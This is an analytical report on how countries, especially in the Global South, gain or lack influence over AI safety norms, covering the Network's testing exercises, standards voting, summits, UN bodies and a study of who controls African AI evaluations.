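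In July 2026 members met in Seoul as the Network completed its first full guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for evaluators outside governments and AI companies. It recommends that they define what they want to measure, choose existing tests that fit, score every model the same way, and check a sample of automated scores against human judgement. It also warns that automation can lead testers to favour whatever a machine can easily mark.

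This is useful for beginners, but it leaves out much of what the Network's joint exercises tested. It mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, which were the main part of the multilingual exercise, and it excludes agents, which members plan to give particular attention next. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test, which a team in Nairobi would have to do to study mobile-money fraud in Kiswahili.

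The guidance shows American influence. NIST wrote in February that the consensus from San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft on benchmark testing, and the July guidance builds on that draft. Other members contributed separate papers. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to first identify which decision a test could change, and to start with cheap tests.

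The guidance is voluntary, but it could gain force through European law. One of its footnotes cites the EU Code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible. A regulator deciding whether a company's test meets that requirement could well use the Network's methods.

### One country, one vote

The Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* explains that standards turn principles into specifications that people can implement, audit and enforce. The main international committee for AI standards, SC 42, is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, and each participating member has one vote. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If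 40 participating members vote, 11 can block a draft.

On paper, no other body that can affect developers treats small countries so equally. In practice, much of the influence comes earlier, when experts write the draft over several years, usually while their employers pay for their time. A company that can spare an engineer for three years will probably shape the text more than a country that appears for the final vote. Cai and Guan also find that Global South countries have limited technical capacity to take part in standards bodies. Consensus is getting harder to reach as well, according to Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC and spoke to Stokel-Walker (2026) for *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

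Companies don't have to follow ISO standards unless a law or contract requires it. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows a separate set of European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. European standards bodies vote on those standards, so Kenya's vote at ISO matters in Europe only when those bodies adopt an ISO text.

### What governments sign at summits

Diplomats negotiate the text of a summit declaration. There is no vote, and each government decides whether to sign, so the text has to be mild to attract many signatures.

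The Seoul summit in May 2024 clearly influenced developers. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies with risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta published its policy days before that summit opened. More than 60 countries, including China, India and Brazil, endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes their refusal to the words "inclusive and sustainable", although the British government cited other reasons, including national security.

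The India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 produced the New Delhi Declaration, which more than 80 governments and international organisations endorsed, this time including the United States and Britain. The declaration is voluntary and deals largely with spreading AI's benefits and widening access to it. Leading developers also made two voluntary commitments in New Delhi, to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. The testing commitment is close to what supporters of wider participation have asked for. It would be more useful if the companies published results by language, so that outsiders could check their progress.

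The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has moved away from AI safety. Its 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety", according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to the 2026 summit, but Tanner and colleagues found that the leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own system for companies to report on AI risks.

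### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN says more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The other 72 member states did not vote.

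No nationality can have more than two members on the UN's AI panel, so Americans can hold at most 5% of the seats, despite their country's lead in computing power. The panel's findings don't need UN approval, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. But the AI panel can't make rules, and its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined even to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

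The panel presented its first report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting and published a non-binding summary of the discussion. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but Tanner and colleagues report that it has no mandate beyond that.

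Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". She urged governments and companies to protect children without waiting for such agreement, as Donmez (2026) reports in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. Some governments are building alternatives, including the new Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai. A new commission at the UN's telecommunications agency brings together heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, but includes no civil society groups or academics.

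### What participation counts measure

In 2025 UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported that 118 countries, most of them developing, were absent from global discussions on AI governance. The World Internet Conference traces the figure to a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, which found that 118 countries had joined none of seven major initiatives, while seven countries had joined all of them. The initiatives were all outside the UN and included the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The count therefore excludes the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency.

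The figure of 118 "absent" countries is out of date as a description of who attends meetings. It counts the UN members that had not joined any of the seven initiatives, which only 75 of the 193 had done. If the 163 delegations in Geneva all came from member states, at least 88 of those 118 countries were there.

Another common figure is that only 6 of 40 countries have signed all five main safety declarations. It comes from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), by a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But two of the five items are texts on military AI, and another is attendance at the Network's first meeting, which isn't a declaration at all. The index's own table gives very different results if we change the list:

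| What a country must have done | Countries, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| All five items | 6 |
| The three items that are not about military AI | 8 |
| Signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations | 20 |

The six are the United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Fifteen countries have done none of the five things. Seven of those, including Denmark and Sweden, are EU members, so they helped make the world's most powerful AI law and are represented in the Network through the EU. South Africa is the only African country in the index, which omits Kenya.

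Counting signatures can also miss countries that took part in negotiating a treaty. Okolo and Raji report that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, but that none of them had signed it by July 2025.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a broader test of participation that includes joint evaluations, standards work and hosting a summit. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) covers 135 countries and also looks at national policy and civil society. These are better guides to how active a country is, but a country could do well on either without influencing the wording of any international text. Measuring influence would require a record of who proposed each passage and whether it stayed in the final text.

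### What does "safety" cover?

Countries also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. The EU's Code and most company thresholds focus mainly on preventing catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic. Some people worry more about harms that are already common. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a pledge on child safety and for action against sexual deepfakes.

The African Union's AI strategy covers a wider range of risks. Okolo and Raji describe four categories: environmental damage, problems within AI systems (such as bias), structural risks (including unemployment and unequal access to AI), and threats to African values. On this view, exclusion from AI is itself a safety problem, so giving a university GPUs would reduce a safety risk, whereas the EU's Code would not count it as safety work.

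Written comments before the Dialogue suggest a similar split. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Those governments did not all represent poor countries, and ranking capacity first doesn't mean they dismiss catastrophic risk. Governments also differed on human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no mention of rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. Access to AI came closest to uniting the participants.

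Cai and Guan argue that the Global South is itself divided into four groups:

- Most African Union members put development first.
- The countries of Southeast Asia try to balance American, European and Chinese rules.
- India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to shape rules of their own.
- Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly rely on regional and UN frameworks.

Cai and Guan expect these countries to cooperate on particular issues, such as affordable computing, rather than act as one bloc. They write that farming, health and education matter more to most of these countries than catastrophic risks from frontier models. This is plausible, but they infer it from national strategies, draft laws and budgets, which are better evidence of what governments plan to spend money on than of what they fear. Their conclusion also fits the Chinese government's emphasis on development.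 Giving most of Africa a single label also hides differences, since Kenya, unlike most of its neighbours, has joined a network that tests advanced models.

### Which venues change what developers do?

Company thresholds have the most direct effect, because staff apply them to a model before its release. European and Californian law comes next, because it allows penalties for companies that ignore their own policies. The Network's methods and technical standards matter when a regulator, customer or developer adopts them. Adoption is slow, but its effects can last for years. Summits have occasionally changed company behaviour, mostly by setting a public deadline. It is hard to name a model that a developer has changed because of the UN panel or the Dialogue, though both are less than a year old.

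Cai and Guan conclude that Global South countries have the most say in forums whose rules are least binding. This is broadly right, but standards committees are a partial exception, because countries have equal votes on texts that can later become legally binding. UN meetings may also influence governments more than developers. Several participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the panel's report had moved the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. A health ministry that reads the report may ask for different tests before it buys a chatbot, and developers do respond to what customers ask for.

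A small country that can spare one engineer would probably influence developers more by sending her to a standards working group for three years than by signing another declaration. Signing takes almost no money or staff time, which helps explain why many governments sign declarations but few send engineers to working groups.

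## Do countries that receive resources gain a say over safety norms?

People who propose sharing chips, training and data with poorer countries often expect this to give those countries influence as well as better research. Gaining influence would take several steps. Suppose a university in Accra gets four GPUs and two years of salaries. Its researchers find that a popular chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Twi, and experts elsewhere begin to treat them as authorities. The Network or a standards committee then invites one of the researchers to join, and she persuades it to recommend testing medical advice in local languages. Finally, developers run those tests before they release a model.

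*Global AI Governance* (2025) argues that Southern countries can't take part meaningfully because they lack computing power, so they first need public pools of it. Okolo and Raji describe a similar process among countries that are already ahead, whose resources give them influence over the rules, and that influence protects their lead.

The chain can break at any step:

| Step | How it can break |
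|---|---|
| Resources lead to research | The chips sit idle, nobody supervises the work, or the grant ends |
| Research leads to recognition | Nobody influential reads it, or the researcher emigrates |
| Recognition leads to a seat | Membership is closed, or the institute can't spare anyone |
| A seat leads to a changed norm | Other members have already written the agenda and the draft |
| A changed norm leads to changed practice | The norm is voluntary and developers ignore it |

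If each of the five steps had an even chance of success, about one funded project in 32 would change what developers do. These odds are invented to illustrate the problem with concentrating on one step. A donor who made the first step certain would raise that share only to one in 16.

### Who controls a test?

The most detailed evidence on the middle of this chain comes from Adan and colleagues, who studied who controls the AI evaluations that African researchers take part in. Their framework, PAAI, takes its name from four dimensions:

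- **Power:** who decides what to test, and who controls the resources for testing it?
- **Access:** who can use those resources, for how long and on what conditions?
- **Adequacy:** is the test rigorous enough, and does it suit the place where people will use the AI system?
- **Independence:** can the evaluators choose what to test, repeat the test, publish the results and continue the work without a provider's approval?

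Power over an evaluation has two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what the evaluation tests and how to score the results. Someone who adds tasks or languages under another institution's scoring rules has only limited design authority, which Adan and colleagues call content authority. Infrastructure authority is control over the compute, data, funding and model access that the evaluation requires.

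They searched academic databases, reports and code repositories for African evaluations from November 2022 to December 2025. They examined 47 of more than 200 sources closely and kept 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have public documents covering at least two of the four dimensions. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

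| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's multilingual exercise | External | External | None | Extractive collaboration |
| Network's agent exercise | Partly Kenyan | External | Minimal | Extractive collaboration |
| Georgia Tech and Google's medical test | External | External | Not assessed | Extractive collaboration |
| Barcelona's ultrasound study | External | External | Not assessed | Extractive collaboration |
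| Uhura | African-led | External | Partial | Dependent innovation |
| AfroBench | African-led | External | Partial | Dependent innovation |
| IrokoBench | African-led | External | Partial | Dependent innovation |
| Qhala's critique of a medical benchmark | African-led | None used | Critique only | Dependent innovation |
| Rwandan review of AI in universities | African-led | None used | Analysis only | Dependent innovation |
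| Lelapa's language model | African-led | Partial | Partial | Constrained independence |
| Sunbird's speech recognition study | African-led | African-led | High | Constrained independence |
| SAfriSenti's study of sentiment in tweets | African-led | African-led | High | Constrained independence |

In extractive collaboration, outsiders control the infrastructure and most or all of the design. In dependent innovation, Africans design the test but need other people's resources to run or continue it. In constrained independence, they design the test and control at least some of the resources, but have too little money or staff to do much more.

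### Twenty GPU-hours

Control over infrastructure can be cheap. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It used about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost $59 at the late-November price of an H100, and paid for them with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. SAfriSenti's team, at two South African universities, collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages without dedicated funding. It used university computers and paid cloud accounts, and volunteers labelled the tweets.

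Lelapa AI had more computing power but less control over it. The company designed its own small language model and tested it on six tasks, using eight A100 GPUs obtained with free Microsoft credits. Microsoft could withdraw those credits, so Adan and colleagues rate Lelapa's independence as partial. AfroBench's team chose the benchmark's tasks and ran a public leaderboard, but depended on credits from Google and OpenAI.

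In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries supplied the ultrasound scans, and the Spanish team did all the analysis on a single consumer graphics card. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images. Another graphics card in Kampala would not have given them a role in designing the study, so a lack of hardware can't explain the study's place in the table.

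The two projects with high independence, however, tested speech recognition and sentiment analysis, not the safety of frontier models. Adan and colleagues classify only three projects as safety tests (both Network exercises and Uhura), and none of these had more than partial independence. That may have little to do with Africa, since anyone who tests a closed model needs the developer's cooperation, and a team in California might not score "high" either. Adan and colleagues plan to apply the framework to evaluators in rich countries, which would provide the missing comparison.

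The ratings also depend on how the researchers define control. They treat a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource but company credits as only partly under its control. This distinction makes sense while the funding lasts, but a foundation can also refuse to renew a grant. If they had coded the Hewlett grant like Microsoft's credits, Sunbird would probably rank with Lelapa.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly build in the link between infrastructure and independence. They present it as an additional finding that design authority alone never produced more than partial independence. But their codebook defines partial independence as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so a team with design authority alone could hardly score higher. The study is therefore more useful for describing who controls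 what than for testing what causes independence.

A sample of 12 is also too small for statistical analysis, and it includes only projects with good public records. The researchers spoke informally with people from several projects to check their interpretations, but did not use these conversations as data. They also could not see private contracts, which might give a team more or less control than its published paper suggests.

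### Kenya writes the tasks, Singapore runs them

Adan and colleagues also coded each member's role in the Network's three published joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, the multilingual and cybersecurity exercise of February 2025, and the agent exercise of July 2025. Ten members and three exercises give 29 records, because the United States did not take part in the third. The pilot's report names only its three leaders (the United States, Britain and Singapore), which ran the models, so seven of those records show no role at all. The two later exercises give a fuller picture:

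| Member | February 2025 exercise | July 2025 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | Led and ran models | Translated and annotated |
| Australia | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Supplied a benchmark and annotated | Added tasks and ran models |
| South Korea | Translated and annotated | Ran models |
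| European Union | Advised on analysis | Ran models |
| United States | Advised on analysis | Did not take part |
| Canada | Translated and annotated | Translated and annotated |
| Kenya | Annotated | Wrote tasks, translated and annotated |

In the multilingual exercise, Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own open-source testing software, and wrote the guide for annotators. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests. Kenya labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them.

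Kenya did more in the agent exercise. It contributed ten tasks, about an eighth of the fraud tasks, and its staff wrote the simulated tools for them. France contributed 13 but took them from an existing dataset. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on Moonshot, and annotators scored the results using Singapore's guide. Kenya therefore gained some authority over the design of the exercise, but the records don't show that it gained any over the infrastructure.

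Institutes that ran models could investigate their own questions. Seah and colleagues report that South Korea's institute ran one agent five times at each of 11 randomness settings and found no significant difference in safety. France's institute rewrote the automated judge's instructions and tried them on a model it hosted itself. Kenya had at least as much reason to revise the instructions, since the judges were especially unreliable in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

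Canada's record looks much like Kenya's, so income alone can't explain who ran the models. Canadian staff translated, annotated and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi and helped with the cybersecurity analysis, but the reports don't mention them running models. Canada and Kenya may both have preferred to contribute language skills. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

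Canada has since influenced the Network in another way, with a paper arguing that evaluators should share as much information as they safely can. The papers that UK AISI listed after the Seoul meeting came from Singapore, Canada and France, but not Kenya. An institute can evidently help shape the discussion of methods without running models in a joint exercise, but it needs people with time to write.

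Kenya could also repeat much of the multilingual exercise without anyone's permission. Vij and colleagues put the test sets on Moonshot, and anyone can download the two models they tested. One of them, Gemma 2, would fit on a single rented H100. The agent exercise would be harder to repeat because its larger agent was a closed model. Changing the Network's scoring guide would be harder still because the other members would have to agree.

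Members' suggestions changed some methods. Discussions among the annotators led to a new "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither category. After feedback from the multilingual exercise, the organisers also moved the automated judges' verdicts to a separate sheet to make them less likely to influence annotators. The reports don't credit either idea to a particular country, but the changes suggest that annotators can have some influence over the rules.

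### Singapore and India

Singapore has about six million people, but its institute has led part of every joint exercise. It also brings together researchers from outside the Network. Singapore AISI's *International Joint Testing Exercise* mentions a conference where more than 100 experts looked for common ground on AI safety.

Singapore is now trying to turn its testing experience into an international standard. In April 2026 it hosted the main AI standards committee, SC 42, and expected more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). It proposed a common method for testing generative AI, covering benchmarks and red-teaming. The proposal's formal label, given in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*, shows that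 the committee has approved work on a technical specification. Members still have to agree on a text, and a technical specification ranks below a full international standard.

Singapore closely followed the chain from resources to expertise to leadership, except that it paid for the resources itself. Its example shows that a small country can influence testing methods, but not that a poor country could do so with donated GPUs.

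India, by contrast, has a large subsidised pool of chips but does not belong to the Network, whose members tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute. So far India has gained more influence by hosting a summit than from its chips. Singh (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, traces how the discussion moved from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to AI's practical effects in New Delhi in 2026. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) likewise notes India's emphasis on how countries share the benefits. India chose the themes and working groups, but Singh also describes the agenda broadening earlier, in Seoul and Paris, so India was not solely responsible for the shift.

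### Has a recipient changed what developers do?

The nearest case is a promise developers made in New Delhi to improve testing across languages. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it alongside Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen. The companies agreed to work with local groups on tests for under-represented languages and cultures. According to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI*, they kept the right to choose the tools, benchmarks and AI systems, and they have to cover only a subset of languages. A company could test one model in Hindi and Bengali with its own questions and say it had complied.

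Their other promise, on usage data, is due by the next summit, in Switzerland, according to Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Press accounts of the pledges mention no deadline for the language tests.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) credits the testing promise to years of research and advocacy by language specialists and others. If that is right, their work led to at least a voluntary norm. But the companies also had commercial reasons to please India, their host. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that India was the company's second-largest market. India's GPU pool has no obvious connection to the promise, and language researchers in many countries had asked for something similar.

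Uhura is a smaller example. In August 2024, OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-4o model included results from the project's tests in five African languages. African researchers therefore influenced what a leading developer measured and published. However, the tests covered knowledge, reading and truthfulness, not whether the model would help with a crime. OpenAI also gave the project free credits and employed several of its co-authors. Those ties are part of why Adan and colleagues rate Uhura as only partly independent, but they may also be why OpenAI used the tests. An evaluator with no ties to a developer can publish more freely but may find it harder to get the developer's attention.

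Kenya's fraud tasks changed what the Network tested. There is no public sign yet that they changed a model.

### Influence without research

*At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) applies the older idea of a "paradox of participation" to AI governance. An organisation can include more people from poorer countries while the same institutions keep control of the money, the agenda and the decisions. Kenya's position in the Network fits this description fairly well, though its staff did get to add tasks.

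Png sees three roles for Global South countries in shaping AI governance: challenging rules that exclude them, explaining risks in their own settings, and offering alternative approaches. She also cites Eric Helleiner's work on global norms that came from the South and that histories tend to ignore.

Campaigners make a similar complaint about AI summits. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) finds that governments have given civil society and academics more chances to take part, but that meaningful participation remains limited. TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* calls the role of Southern civil society largely symbolic. These groups are hardly neutral, since they want a larger role for themselves, but the records of the joint exercises support the same conclusion.

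Governments can often get more from developers through legal power than through research. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Altman told his staff that officials would approve each customer during a preview period. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The American government has excellent AI researchers, but it has power over these companies mainly because they are in the United States.

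India has used this kind of power too. Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) describes rules from February 2026 that require online platforms to label AI-generated content and to remove unlawful content within three hours of a government or court order. Companies must follow these rules, whereas they can choose which languages to test. The rules cover content on platforms, not the testing of frontier models. An opinion article, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), urges India to use legislation to shape AI safety as well.

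Kenya has much less bargaining power on its own, because a developer could leave its market at little cost. A bloc such as the African Union would be harder to ignore. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that coalitions of Global South countries could affect how the world governs catastrophic AI risks. One precedent they cite is the dispute over drug patents, in which developing countries won a 2001 World Trade Organization declaration that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health.

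That victory also depended on technical capacity. India and Brazil could make cheap versions of patented HIV drugs, so they had an alternative if negotiations failed. Chinese open-weight models may give governments a similar alternative now, but governments that rely on them will need people who can tell whether the models are safe.

Abungu and colleagues also point to countries that host data centres or supply workers to judge model answers. Hosting gives a government something to regulate, but a company that dislikes the rules can build its next site elsewhere. Developers can move annotation work even more easily, and they now train models partly on tasks that are checked automatically. *Architecture Without an Architect?* gives a better reason to listen to hosts, which is that dangerous work can move to countries that stay outside an agreement. This gives Malaysia and Brazil, which have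 large data centres, more bargaining power than Malawi.

Market size, law and votes therefore seem to matter more than research capacity in deciding whether companies must test their models. Research capacity matters more in choosing the test. If India required "adequate" safety testing in Hindi, a regulator without its own experts would probably have to accept whatever test the companies chose, much as the New Delhi promise lets companies choose their own.

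### Terms that would give recipients control

Adan and colleagues propose terms for joint tests and access programmes, and check which of them Kenya had in the agent exercise:

| Proposed term | Kenya in the agent exercise |
|---|---|
| Each participant leads at least one type of harm or set of tasks, including its scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote tasks but did not lead or set the scoring |
| Each participant gets compute and model access directly | Not met: Singapore ran the tests |
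| Access lasts several years, on written terms that participants can see | No public record |
| Tasks reflect local risks, and organisers check automated judges in each language | Partly met: the tasks did, but the judges were unreliable in Kiswahili |
| Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met: Kenyan staff were co-authors, but no documented right to reuse the tests |

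Long-term funding matters because safety testing has to continue as models change. None of the 12 African projects had all three of its own compute, a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has a team and a mandate, but no documented compute. The company credit programmes that the projects used did not renew automatically, and none of these programmes made public its rules on what researchers may publish.

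A small team would not cost much. At the stipend paid to the Cape Town fellows, four people would cost about $446,000 over three years. Renting one H100 continuously for the same period would add about $78,000. The total, about $524,000, is a little less than an average grant from Britain's Alignment Project. Commercial model fees, offices and travel would add to this, but stipends would still be the largest expense, and a funder that paid only for chips would not cover them.

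Direct model access would let Kenya do what France and South Korea did, such as changing the judge's instructions or repeating a surprising result. For an open-weight model, this mainly requires rented GPUs. For a closed model, the organisers would have to persuade the developer to give every participating institute an account with enough credits to repeat the tests. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that leading companies have already committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but African institutes will gain little if the companies choose only American and British evaluators.

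Leading part of an exercise takes more work. The agent report lists four authors from Kenya, 12 from Singapore and 14 from Australia, so Kenya might reasonably decline to lead without funding for staff. Several countries could share the work. *Voice and Access in AI*, which treats access to AI and a voice in governing it as connected problems, recommends stronger regional bodies. One of these could lead tests in Kiswahili and Hausa with staff from Kenya, Tanzania and Nigeria.

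If every member set its own scoring rules, nobody could compare the results across languages. Singapore's common guide largely avoided that problem. The Network could keep a shared set of tasks and scores while letting each participant add a section with its own harms and pass marks. If both agents passed the shared fraud tasks in Kiswahili but failed Kenya's section, members would have a specific disagreement to investigate.

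The right to publish also needs limits for tests on weapons or hacking. The Canadian paper suggests withholding dangerous details while explaining a test's purpose and methods. Fraud tests like Kenya's would require much less secrecy. An agreement made before testing could let the lead institute ask to delay publication on specific security grounds, but not because a result embarrassed a developer.
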